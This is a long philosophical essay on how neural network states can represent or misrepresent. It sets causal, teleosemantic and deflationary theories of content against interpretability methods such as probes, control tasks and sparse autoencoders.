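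Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the demand for a probability of 1 was a mistake, though not one that undermined the whole project. Hardly any real signal meets this demand. The spring in a gauge, for example, can always break. Dretske replied to this kind of worry by treating some conditions, such as a working spring, as fixed. He admitted that the choice of which conditions to fix is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic.

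### Horses, and cows at night

Suppose a researcher shows an image classifier 1,000 images. Of these, 100 show horses, 100 show cows at night and 800 show neither. One unit fires on 95 of the horses, 60 of the cows and nothing else. She would like to say that the unit stands for horses and fires in error on the 60 cows. The table compares this account of what the unit stands for with two others.

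| Possible content | Images that fit | Uncertainty before (bits) | Uncertainty left (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Probability, given that the unit fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 100 | 0.469 | 0.193 | 0.276 | 0.61 |
| Horse or cow at night | 200 | 0.722 | 0.254 | 0.468 | 1 |
| One of the 155 images on which the unit fires | 155 | 0.622 | 0 | 0.622 | 1 |

The unit carries about 0.28 bits about "horse" and 0.47 bits about "horse or cow at night". If a state stands for whatever it carries the most information about, "horse or cow at night" is the better candidate, and the 60 firings are not mistakes, since each of those images did show a horse or a cow at night. Dretske's stricter definition gives the same result. When the unit fires, the probability of a horse is only 95/155, so the unit doesn't carry the information that there is a horse.

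The unit also missed five horses and 40 cows. These misses would still be errors if the unit stood for horses or cows at night, but they no longer count as errors under the property in the last row of the table, being one of the 155 images on which the unit fires. No property can score higher than that one. By this measure, every state stands for exactly what activates it, so it can never be wrong.

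Fodor argued that theories of this kind have a general problem with error. If a state stands for whatever causes it, then whatever it stands for must be there whenever the state occurs. Correlations can be more or less reliable, he wrote, but "there is no sense to the notion of a miscorrelation". This became known as the disjunction problem, because the theory implies that the state stands for a disjunction, "horse or cow at night", instead of "horse". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* has a more extreme example, in which both dogs and blows to the head cause someone to think of a dog, though her thought is surely not about dogs-or-blows-to-the-head. Fodor still considered some kind of causal theory the best hope of explaining representation.

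One repair is to say that a unit stands only for what activates it in good conditions, such as daylight. The philosopher Robert Cummins objects, in *Covariance II*, that nobody can specify the good conditions without relying on facts about meaning. The example supports his objection, because darkness is a bad condition for a unit that stands for horses but a good one for a unit that stands for horses or cows at night.

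In 1987 Fodor proposed a subtler repair, which he called asymmetric dependence. Cows at night set off the unit only because they look like horses. If horses didn't set it off, cows wouldn't either, but if someone trained the network to tell them apart, only horses would set it off. Cummins replied that the asymmetry depends on how one imagines breaking each connection. Suppose the unit responds to a horse-like outline. If a researcher disconnects the unit from the outline, neither horses nor cows set it off. If she instead covers every horse with a blanket that hides its outline, only cows set it off, which is the opposite of what Fodor needs. Fodor must therefore imagine one sort of change for horses and another for cows. A researcher could try all of these changes on a network, but she couldn't determine from the results which of them should count.

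Cummins also describes a tribe that needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children learn to catch them by practising on shrews, and one child, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse. Only shrews have ever caused the relevant state in her. Yet the state seems to stand for mice, because the purpose of the training is to catch mice. We could not discover this by correlating her state with the animals she has met.

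### What a state is for

Dretske used training to explain how a representation can be wrong. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects her until a structure in her head responds to birds. Later she sees an aeroplane and says "bird". Dretske held that the structure still stands for birds, because it developed to carry information about birds, and that it misrepresents the aeroplane. Blue ink on a map likewise means water even where the mapmaker has used it by mistake.

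Fodor argued that this doesn't solve the problem. One difficulty is that an aeroplane flying past during the lessons would have set off the same structure, so perhaps the child was learning "bird or aeroplane" all along. Dretske's treatment of another example makes this objection harder to dismiss. Everything that a teacher calls water also contains oxygen. To show that the child learns *water* and not *contains oxygen*, Dretske proposed testing her on rust, which contains oxygen but which she won't call water. But if her reaction to rust after the lessons shows what she learned, her reaction to the aeroplane should count too.

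Ruth Millikan distinguished what a thing does from what it is for. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump blood, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and passed hearts on. Function, on Millikan's definition, depends on a thing's history and not merely on its present dispositions, so a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping and is failing to perform it. Likewise, a state whose function is to indicate horses fails to perform that function when it responds to a cow.

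Millikan works out what a sign stands for mainly by looking at its *consumer*, meaning whatever responds to it. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), the philosopher David Papineau illustrates this with monkeys. One monkey produces a call, another responds, and the response determines when the call is true. Suppose the second monkey responds by climbing a tree, and climbing has helped monkeys only when there was a leopard. The call then stands for a leopard, even if most calls are false alarms.

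In the classifier, the consumers are the later layers. Suppose they output "horse" whenever the unit fires, which is right 95 times and wrong 60 times. If training kept the unit because of cases like the 95, the unit stands for horses and misrepresents the cows as horses, as the researcher wanted to say. This is so even though the unit carries more information about "horse or cow at night". The unit had to correlate with horses to some degree to be useful, but its strongest correlation no longer determines its content.

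Extending this account from natural selection to training needs further argument, because a classifier isn't descended from less successful classifiers in the way a heart is descended from earlier hearts. The philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, varitel semantics, addresses this by allowing learning to create functions. As Harding (2023) explains the theory in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a *task function* is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. A component represents a property when the information it carries about that property helps to explain how the system performs the task function. Back-propagation seems to qualify as learning, since it adjusts the weights in response to error.

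Basing function on history has the odd consequence that two identical networks can differ in what their states stand for. Suppose a random-number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained classifier. Both networks would give the same answer for every image, but only the trained one would have states that stand for horses. A researcher who accepts this has to study how a network came about as well as its activations.

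### Tracking horses or lowering the loss

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, applies the problem to interpretability. Suppose a network's horse direction sometimes activates for a cow at night. A researcher who looks only at correlations may conclude that the direction responds to a mixture of unrelated things, when in fact it stands for horses and sometimes activates in error. Wentworth says that to tell the difference, she must find out what training optimised the direction to do. He doesn't commit to this account of function, but thinks it at least deals with error, which correlational methods don't.

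Petersen raises a difficulty about language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of text. A model that continues a flat-earther's essay with "the earth is flat" may be doing exactly what training rewarded, so it is hard to see how it could be wrong by its own standard. A similar doubt applies to the classifier. Its training lowered the loss, a single number that measures how far its answers were from the desired ones, so perhaps the unit's only function is to lower that number.

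Natural selection favoured hearts only because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but pumping blood is still the heart's function, since pumping is how hearts helped. In the same way, a unit can have the function of tracking horses because tracking them is how it lowered the loss.

It is harder to say exactly what the unit did to lower the loss. Philosophers have long argued over a similar question about what a frog's eye detects when the frog snaps at a fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the rival hypothesis that selection favoured the eye for locating black dots, which are often flies. Fodor thought that appealing to selection could not settle which of two descriptions is right when both fit the same cases. *Darwin and Disjunction* replies that a state solves an evolutionary problem only under some descriptions,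 and that theories of how animals forage could not generalise otherwise. An ecologist has a reason to prefer "fly", because frogs get food from flies and not from dots as such.

The reply is weaker for a classifier. If the training set contained no cows at night, responding to horses and responding to horse-like outlines might have lowered the loss equally. If the unit stands for horse-like outlines, it isn't wrong when it responds to a cow that has one. The label "horse" is some reason to think the unit stands for horses, but that reason depends on what the labelers meant, not on any difference the labels made to the weights.

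Several readers of the dialogue objected to the appeal to function. One pointed out that if nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, selection never acted against mistaking one for a horse. This reader suggested using future selection instead, so that a response is a malfunction if later experience would remove it. But then the content of a state would depend on what someone does later. The 60 firings would be errors if the researcher continues training with the cows labelled "not horse", but correct if she relabels both horses and cows as "large animal".

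Another reader doubted that training optimises individual components at all, because a network could recognise objects perfectly with units that respond to odd mixtures, such as "horse or night cow or submarine", if it had enough of them in the right arrangement. Suppose a second unit fires on submarines and on the same 60 cows, and the network answers "horse" only when the first unit's output is greater than the second's. The network now gets all 60 cows right, although the first unit still fires on them.

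Despite this objection, training does put pressure on components, because back-propagation works out how the error depends on every weight. But the effect of each weight depends on the other weights. In the example, the function of tracking horses belongs to the difference between the two units, not to either unit alone. A researcher therefore cannot call a unit's firing an error until she knows what later layers do with it. Another reader warned that her tools can also give misleading results. An entry in a sparse autoencoder may respond to raccoons even though the network's own cat detector does not.

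Another proposal dropped function and judged a state by the predictions it leads to. Someone who sees a cow at night and confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse is wrong, but someone who expects either animal is not. A researcher can test this without knowing the network's history, but it assumes that the predictions are already about something. That assumption is fairly safe for a classifier's final answer, because people decided which output is the score for "horse", but not for a unit that affects only other hidden units.

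### Harding's three criteria

Jacqueline Harding avoids much of this dispute by letting the experimenter specify the task. She divides a language model at some layer into an upstream part, which produces an activation from the input, and a downstream part, which turns the activation into an output. She proposes that the activations at that layer represent a property of the input if they carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. She regards these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a complete definition.

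One of her examples involves BERT, a language model from Google. Suppose BERT judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, the researcher needs to know what would show that BERT represents parts of speech, and that it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb.

To show *information*, the experimenter must train a probe that predicts the property accurately on inputs it has not seen. Subtracting the probe's average loss, in bits, from the property's entropy also gives a lower bound on the mutual information, because the loss cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains given the activations. The best possible probe for horses on the horse unit would have a loss of 0.193 bits, which gives 0.469 − 0.193 = 0.276 bits. But a probe for "horse or cow at night" would also succeed, so this test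 does not establish which of the two contents the unit has.

To show *use*, a researcher must remove some of the information about the property, leave the rest of the activation alone, and find that performance gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If an intervention on the information about whether the subject is singular or plural changes both probabilities to 50 per cent, that is evidence of use. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99 per cent and "were" at 1 per cent, that is not evidence of use, even if those answers count as worse on the task.

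Nobody knows in advance how the downstream part of the network decodes an activation, so Harding uses probes as proxies for the ways it might. The intervention must make the outputs of every plausible successful probe for the property less certain, and leave the outputs of probes for other properties almost unchanged. Harding accepts that in practice an experimenter can check only a sample of probes and properties, and treats the evidence for representation as a matter of degree.

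The system must use the *information* an activation carries, so it isn't enough to show that the activation has effects. Dretske drew the same distinction using the example of a friend who announces his arrival with a special pattern of knocks. The knocks also frighten a fly, but any equally loud knocks would have frightened it. Only someone who responds to the pattern is responding to the information that the friend has arrived.

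To show *misrepresentation*, the experimenter starts with an input that the system gets wrong. She changes the activation so that the probes' outputs move towards the true value of the property, again leaving other properties alone, and checks whether the system's output improves. In the BERT example, she would push the activation for "waltzes" from "verb" towards "noun". If misrepresentation explains the mistake, BERT should then assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

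The first two criteria together come close to saying that a state makes a property available to later layers. The third is what brings in standing for, and the horse unit shows how much it adds. Suppose that the network answers "yes" exactly when the unit fires, and that its task is to find horses. It makes 65 mistakes, 60 about cows and five about horses. If the experimenter corrects the unit so that it fires on all and only the horses, every mistake disappears. If she corrects it so that it fires on all the horses and all the cows at night, she fixes the five missed horses but adds 40 new mistakes about cows. So correction favours "horse", although mutual information favoured "horse or cow at night". (A single unit cannot change what it indicates about one of these without changing what it indicates about the other, so the experimenter has to relax the rule about leaving other properties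 alone.)

But suppose the task is to find large animals, and the horses and cows are the only large animals in the set. Correcting the unit for "horse or cow at night" now removes all 45 mistakes, while correcting it for "horse" fixes five and adds 60. The network and its activations are the same as before, but changing the task has changed what the unit gets wrong.

Harding calls her notion of representation task-relative, and says that she stipulates the task to avoid the question of whether a model's states have meaning independently of human interpretation. Training does not supply an obvious task for a language model, because developers train it in several stages with different objectives, and people then use it for tasks that none of those stages optimised. *Use and usability* (2026) similarly concludes that information alone doesn't allow for misrepresentation in neuroscience and computer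 science. A researcher has to add either a task or a restriction on the format in which information counts as usable. For example, if information counts as usable only when a linear decoder can read it, the mistakes of the best linear decoder may be misrepresentations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use Harding's criteria to say when activations qualify as representations. They describe a representation as corresponding to features of the input data "and hence the external world", which goes further than Harding, whose criteria concern properties of inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the criteria to a small network that compares pairs of inputs, such as two faces with the same or different expressions. One of the network's internal states tracks whether a pair matches,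 and the network uses this to produce its answer. When a version of the network treats two different inputs as the same and gives the wrong answer, it is natural, according to the paper, to say that the state misrepresents them.

Others would drop the third criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for identifying beliefs, for which the paper sets its own requirements, including accuracy and use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes explanations less general. It also argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a test for representation need not mention misrepresentation. That may be right about explaining success and failure, since a wrong state can still lead to a right answer if a later layer compensates. But in the horse example, "horse"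 and "horse or cow at night" both pass a test for information, and scrambling the unit would damage performance whichever of them it stood for. An experimenter would need a test that involves error to choose between them.

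## The view that the interpreter assigns what a state represents

Changing the task from finding horses to finding large animals changed which of the horse unit's responses were errors. One possible explanation is that the unit never had a content of its own. On this view, content is part of a researcher's explanation, and she calls the unit a horse unit because that description suits what she wants to explain.

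### A computation and a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan defends this view in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). She sets out three claims in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. The first is that treating a mental or neural state as a representation does not presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about. The second is that a state of the same kind could have had a different content, or none. The third is that people always attribute content for some practical purpose, to describe features of the mind that are not in themselves about anything.

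In *How to think about mental content* (2013), Egan takes a device that adds as her model. A physical system computes addition, she says, if we can map its states to numbers so that going into the state for *n* and then the state for *m* always causes it to go into the state for *n* + *m*. Egan calls these numbers the states' mathematical content. A more realistic example is David Marr's theory of early vision, which includes a filter that smooths the pattern of light on the retina and measures how sharply the light changes from place to place. The filter would compute the same function if it were part of an ear, or of a brain in a vat. Similarly, the brain may guide a hand to a cup by subtracting the hand's position from the cup's, and a sailor could use the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure.

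The function alone doesn't explain how an animal sees edges. Egan therefore adds an "ecological component", made up of general facts about the animal's normal surroundings, such as that sharp changes in light tend to occur where objects end. With the computation and these facts, we can explain why the animal succeeds without referring to content. If a theorist adds that a state represents an edge, Egan calls this a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the computation to the ability being explained. The gloss also lets the theorist count some runs of the process as accurate and others as mistakes.

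Egan applies this to the frog that snaps at flies. The state in the frog's brain correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. A theorist might choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain how the process helps it survive, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works. A commenter on her post objected that "prey-catching mechanism" is already an interpretation, so the theory was never neutral. Egan replied that theorists do describe their target in terms of content, but that this doesn't mean their explanation has to.

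The main argument for her view is that rival theories need something outside the network to determine what a state represents. Neither mutual information nor function singled out "horse" as what the horse unit stands for, and Harding's criteria did so only once an experimenter had chosen the task. In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan argues that Shea's function-based theory also secures determinate content only by appealing to pragmatic considerations. Content also seems to add nothing to an explanation of what the network does. A researcher who knows the network's weights can work out its answer to any photograph, and if she also knows how the unit's activity correlates with horses, she can explain why the answers are usually right.

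*Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) argues, against Egan, that content is a genuine part of the explanation in some areas of cognitive neuroscience. For example, "it represents horses" arguably covers countless arrangements of pixels at once and supports predictions about new photographs, which a list of weights does not, but "it correlates with horses" supports the same predictions. To show that content adds to the explanation, Egan's critics need a case in which two states have the same causes, effects and correlations but differ in what they explain.

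### What talk of representation does for a science

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Andrew Richmond sets aside the question of what representation is. He argues that a concept can help a science in other ways than by naming a property. He therefore rejects the inference that because neuroscientists explain things by talking of representations, they must be attributing a special property to parts of the brain. People who make this inference commonly go on to conclude that philosophers must define the property.

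Suppose someone finds a computer on a beach and wants to know how it works. She will probably treat some voltages as 1s and others as 0s, guess that a certain circuit adds, and test the guess. Thinking of the voltages as representing numbers lets her use arithmetic to model the circuit. Researchers similarly describe the gears of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, in terms of the Sun and Moon. Richmond thinks neuroscientists likewise use the environment to model the brain. When they say that a brain area represents faces, they use the relation between an object's visible features and its being a face to model what happens between the eye and that area.

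On this view, researchers who call a response a misrepresentation are saying that it departs from the model. They can ignore the departure, as they might ignore errors due to tiredness, or study it if it reveals something about the mechanism, as when people see a face in an electrical outlet. The response to a convincing fake face therefore matters for what it shows about how people recognise faces, and there is no deep question about whether the brain got it wrong.

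Richmond still thinks evidence can favour one description over another. For example, activity in a rodent's hippocampus, a region involved in navigation, correlates with the animal's location and with the direction it is about to turn. But it correlates with the turn only because animals tend to move to one side before turning, so "location" gives the better model.

Hochstein, in *When Naturalisms Collide*, doubts that anyone can study what representations do for science without asking what they are, because he thinks each inquiry already relies on the other. Machine learning provides some support for this. An engineer who calls every layer's output a representation is usually not using the environment to model anything. Before Richmond can set her usage aside as a different one, he needs some idea of which talk of representation he is trying to explain.

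### How brain researchers use the word

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested how researchers apply the word "representation". They sent 14,338 emails, advertised online, and received 736 completed surveys. After exclusions, they analysed answers from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Each respondent read four short descriptions of experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures, with figures showing the data. Respondents then rated their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with six statements: that the brain activity represented the picture, was about it, identified it, carried information about it, responded to it, and processed it.

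| What respondents read | Effect on their answers |
|---|---|
| Either a single neuron or a whole brain area responds to faces | Very little difference |
| An area responds either to faces only or to faces and houses | Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when it responded to faces only; the difference for neuroscientists was not significant |
| An area responds to faces, with or without evidence that it belongs to a larger network | No detectable effect on "represents" |
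| An area that responds to faces also responds, once, to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it misrepresented the house |

A very large majority in each discipline said that cognition involves representations. Yet when asked whether the activity in these examples represented anything, the neuroscientists and psychologists were, on average, close to "neither agree nor disagree". Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting between confident agreement and confident disagreement. They were much more willing to say that the activity responded to the pictures or processed them. Favela and Machery concluded that the concept is imprecise and that scientists should perhaps reform or abandon it.

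A middle answer can also mean that the description left out something the respondent wanted to know. This is less plausible for the larger-network example, which included evidence of use and still made no detectable difference. In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) objected that scientists model traffic as a fluid without believing that it is one, so asking them whether traffic is a fluid would miss what the concept does for them. But those scientists would presumably say firmly that traffic is not a fluid, whereas the brain researchers were unsure. The comparison shows that a concept can be useful without sorting things into kinds, but it doesn't explain why the brain researchers hesitated.

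Favela and Machery later suggested that loose usage might help science, in a podcast discussion with three of their critics (Middlebrooks 2025, *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*). Their example was "gene", whose vagueness may let molecular and behavioural biologists talk to one another. Machery argued that science often advances when ideas move between fields through equivocation. Favela said he would still rather get rid of "representation" altogether.

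In the same discussion, Egan denied that neuroscientists are confused. She thinks they mean something causal or informational, and call it representation to connect it with abilities such as seeing or grasping, which everyone already describes in terms of success and failure. Machery replied that if neuroscientists meant only something causal, they would have treated "represents" like "responds to", but they didn't. This is a fair objection to her account of what neuroscientists mean, but it doesn't affect her claim that their explanations could do without content.

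The neurologist John Krakauer was the least tolerant of loose usage. In *Where did real representations go*, he calls such usage "a sad fate for a concept as deep and important as representation". In the discussion, he said that physiologists rarely use the word for the stretch reflex, but others use it for the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex because the task there is more cognitive. For him, real representation lets an architect picture a building and alter it in his head, an ability that patients can lose through brain disease. He called it "a conscious, overt moment of use", although he later allowed for unconscious representations. His examples are closer to making something present than to standing for it.

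Rosa Cao, a philosopher and former neuroscientist, would let each field keep its own usage as long as nobody presents one as an explanation of another. She observed that computer scientists call any activation in a deep network a representation, to describe how information changes from stage to stage. This change is re-encoding, and engineers can describe it this way without giving a gloss in Egan's sense, because they aren't claiming that the activation is accurate or mistaken.

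### One unit, two descriptions

Suppose a small network receives readings from two smoke sensors, one in the kitchen and one in the hall. Each gives 0 for no smoke, 1 for a little and 2 for a lot. A hidden unit averages the two readings. The network turns on a warning light whenever the average is above 0, and the sprinklers only when it is above 1.5.

Someone explaining the light will say that a positive value represents smoke in at least one room. Someone explaining the sprinklers will say that a value of 2 represents heavy smoke in both rooms, since no other pair of readings averages above 1.5. On Egan's account, both are good glosses, the choice between them depends on which behaviour one is explaining, and there is no further question about what the unit really represents.

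The choice of description affects what counts as a mistake. If steam from a kettle makes the kitchen sensor read 1 while the hall sensor reads 0, the average is 0.5 and the light comes on. The unit has misrepresented steam as smoke under the first description, but it is not mistaken under the second, because its value is not 2 and the two rooms do not both contain heavy smoke.

Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, uses a similar case to question whether Egan can keep mathematical content apart from the gloss. He describes a gate that we can interpret as computing either "and" or "or", and each interpretation explains a different ability. He argues that if the theory does not distinguish between the interpretations, the mathematical content is only a gloss too. The smoke unit also computes "or" if we count any positive number as "on", and "and" if we count only 2. Egan's position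 is stronger for artificial networks than for brains, because programmers have settled which numbers the machine's states stand for. The unit computes an average whatever anyone is trying to explain, even if the explainer chooses whether to describe that average as "and" or "or".

### Whether a network can be wrong by its own lights

Critics object that this leaves nothing for the network itself to be wrong about. If the owner of the house says that the network thinks there is smoke, she seems to be stating a fact about the network, but on Egan's account she is partly reporting her own choice of description. Someone interested only in the sprinklers could deny that the unit was wrong without disagreeing with her about anything inside the network. Neander (2015), in *Why I’m Not a Content Pragmatist*, complains that people who hold such a view agree with the eliminativist that content is not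 real but keep talking about it. Hutto and Myin (2021), in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, welcome the result, arguing that the deflationary arguments, if they succeed, give us reason to think that some forms of cognition have no content.

The natural reply is that a gloss has to fit the computation and the surroundings. Heavy smoke in the kitchen alone and heavy smoke in the hall alone both give an average of 1, so no purpose could justify saying that the smoke unit represents which room the smoke is in. The same test applies to the sentences produced by a tool that puts activations into words. Egan also compares content to a temperature scale, in a passage quoted in *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). Just as 212°F and 100°C are the same temperature, different contents can pick out the same underlying state. A temperature report can be false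 even though it depends on a choice of scale.

This answers the charge that any description is acceptable, but not the charge about error. Converting Fahrenheit to Celsius never makes a wrong reading right, but changing the unit's description from "smoke in at least one room" to "heavy smoke in both rooms" makes its wrong response to steam right. The constraints rule out many descriptions, but they leave at least two that differ on when the unit is mistaken. Someone who thinks that training gives states functions can say that training determines when the unit is mistaken, but Egan would reply that it does so only under a description that somebody has chosen.

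For a smoke alarm, this conclusion is easy to accept. The owner can call the alarm wrong by her own standards, since she bought it to detect smoke. Much of what she might mean by "the network thinks there is smoke" is also still true. Steam affects the unit as a little smoke would, and the unit's response turns on the light, so one layer has made something available to the next. Egan's account is compatible with all such claims and rejects only the claim that the state was false in itself.

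The account is harder to accept when Egan extends it to people, as she does in the book and the podcast. A gloss is itself something a person means. If that person's meaning is also only a gloss, it seems to need another interpreter, and so on without end, much like the inner signs in the regress argument. Egan says that representation belongs primarily to public language, and that people model their private states on it. But marks and sounds seem to have meanings only because people use them with something in mind. One could avoid the regress by limiting the view to artificial networks, so that people's thoughts have contents of their own and a network's states have only the contents people give them. But one would then have to say what people have that networks lack, which requires the kind of theory of content Egan hoped to do without.

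## Whether readable information is enough

Researchers rarely settle what content is before they look inside a network. They usually check whether they can read a property off its activations, and if they can, they often report that the network represents it. Whether this follows depends on how much a state has to do to count as a representation. *Use and usability*, in which philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists compare how their fields use the word, sorts the common answers into three levels.

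### Information, usable information and use

At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Any non-constant function of the input counts, so every hidden layer represents the network's input. By the same standard, a person's heart rate represents how anxious she is. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. At Level 3, later parts of the system must actually use it.

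A rat looking for food in a maze may have a brain state that varies with the texture of the walls. That state represents the texture at Level 1. Texture doesn't help the rat solve the maze, but it might help the rat find a place to climb out. So whether the state represents texture at Level 2 depends on whether the researcher describes the task as solving the maze or as finding food. The state represents texture at Level 3 only if it affects what the rat does.

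Format matters because information can be present but hard to extract. The signals that leave the eye vary with what the animal is looking at, but a simple weighted sum of them cannot distinguish cats from other things. Later stages of the brain put the same information into a form in which a weighted sum can. Researchers therefore often count information as usable if a linear probe can read it. This criterion depends on assumptions about the reader as much as about the signals, since an encrypted file is usable to someone with the key.

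| Level | What a researcher checks | What she can learn | What she cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | Whether the state varies with the property | How each layer transforms its input | Which of several correlated properties is the content, and when the state is in error |
| 2. Usable information | Whether a simple decoder can read a property that matters for the task | How the system could perform the task | Whether it does so in that way, and which task or decoder is the right one to consider |
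| 3. Used information | Whether the state affects what happens next | Which states produce a behaviour, including a particular mistake | What format the information has and exactly what the state represents |

The paper does not rank the levels because they suit different purposes. An engineer reusing a network's activations for a new task needs them to be usable, whether or not the original network used them.

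The "exclusive or" network, which detects whether exactly one of its two inputs is on, shows what a researcher misses by staying at Level 1. The two inputs together determine the answer, so they already carry all the information about it, which is 1 bit if the four combinations are equally common. No linear probe on the inputs alone gets all four combinations right, but one that also reads the hidden unit does. The hidden unit adds no information, because a layer can never carry more information about something than the input it computes from. A network can therefore at best preserve information at Level 1, but it can make that information readable by a linear probe, which is a gain at Level 2.

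The levels do not correspond to the two meanings of "represent". Level 1 requires little more than re-encoding, and Level 3 comes close to making something available to later layers. But Level 2 already includes some states that seem to make an absent thing present, such as activity in a mouse's brain that traces a path the mouse has never taken through a maze. And if states have functions, a state can stand for something even when nothing uses it, just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping.

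How a state is used does not settle what it stands for either. Someone who puts on prism glasses reaches to one side of a cup. Her visual system still carries as much information about the cup's position as before, so nothing is wrong at Level 1. *Use and usability* suggests that she misuses intact information. One could also say that a state in her visual system misrepresents the cup's position, because its effects would suit a cup further to the left. An experimenter could trace every cause from her eye to her hand without finding out which description is right.

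### What a probe's success leaves open

Suppose a probe on the tenth layer of an image classifier identifies horses 95 per cent of the time. The pixels determine whether the picture shows a horse, so a flexible enough probe could have done as well on the photograph. If most of the horses in the photographs stand on grass, the probe may be detecting grass. The later layers may also ignore the direction the probe found, as the next layer did in one version of the two-number network.

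The probe may also have learned to do the task itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a check for this, called a control task. Researchers at the time commonly trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always be tag 17 and "ran" always tag 4, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags instead. Nothing in ELMo's training would have arranged its activations by these tags, so a probe that predicted them well must have memorised which word had which tag.

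Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its *selectivity*. Probes that were about equally accurate on real parts of speech differed widely in selectivity, and linear probes were more selective than probes with a hidden layer. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate about parts of speech than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective, so it was not obvious which layer represented parts of speech better.

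The random tags show how little Level 1 requires. An activation that identifies the word as "dog" also carries the information that its tag is 17, because each word always has the same tag. So at Level 1, ELMo represented tags that Hewitt and Liang had only just made up. Selectivity helps a researcher judge how much of the work of extracting a property she has left to the probe, which is a Level 2 question. But even a highly selective probe can read a property that the network never uses.

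### Readable features in untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so what they find may come from the network and not from the researcher. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested them on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers in several ways. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the trained and the random models and compared the results.

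One kind of measure is how closely the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The other is automated interpretability, in which a language model reads passages that make an entry positive and writes an explanation, such as "words for animals". A model given only that explanation must then identify which other passages make the entry positive. On this second measure, 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones on both kinds of measure.

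This can happen because random weights can preserve structure already in their input. Take the activation (2.0, 1.0), which is dog at strength 2 along (0.6, 0.8) plus car at strength 1 along (0.8, −0.6). Suppose a layer with randomly chosen weights turns any pair (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + 2*y*, *y* − *x*). The layer sends the dog direction to (2.2, 0.2) and the car direction to (−0.4, −1.4). It sends the whole activation to (4.0, −1.0), which is still dog at strength 2 plus car at strength 1, because 2 × (2.2, 0.2) + (−0.4, −1.4) = (4.0, −1.0). A sparse autoencoder could find a dog direction in the new layer, although the layer has learned nothing about dogs. Real layers also apply steps such as ReLU, which distort the pattern but don't necessarily destroy it.

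Language models receive each word as its own list of numbers, so an entry that responds to "horse" in a random network may only reflect which word came in. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from a random network and measure how abstract the features are. If an entry responds to sarcasm in a trained network and nothing similar turns up in the random one, that is some reason to think training produced it.

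A direction that people can interpret is therefore not always one that the network learned to use. Removing the dog direction would change everything the random layers compute afterwards, so in one sense they do use it. But their final output is noise, so the direction doesn't help the network do anything. This is why Harding's test of use requires worse performance on a task, not just a changed output.

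In a January 2025 post, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, the interpretability researchers Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq made a more general argument. They distinguished features of the activations, which explain the statistical patterns in a layer's output, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. A method that examines only the activations will tend to find the first kind. Since the activations depend on the data, many of those patterns may come from the data rather than from the model's computations.

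Suppose a layer has one direction for red things and another for cars. A researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on 1,000 photographs, of which 300 show red cars, 50 show other red things and 100 show cars of other colours. If the autoencoder has one entry for "red" and another for "car", they are active 350 and 400 times, or 750 times in all. If it has separate entries for "red car", "other red thing" and "other car", they are active only 450 times in all. Training rewards keeping most entries at zero, so it favours the three entries, and the researcher then reports a feature for red cars. If later layers treat red in the same way wherever it occurs, this feature is evidence that red cars were common in her photographs, but not of how the network works.

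Training shapes a layer's activations according to what later layers do with them, which gives some reason to expect that the two kinds of feature will often coincide. *Use and usability* calls it reasonable, though not always justified, to assume that a system uses information that is relevant and easy to decode. Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument shows that a researcher can't use activations alone, however many she collects, to find out how often this assumption fails. The argument doesn't answer that question either.

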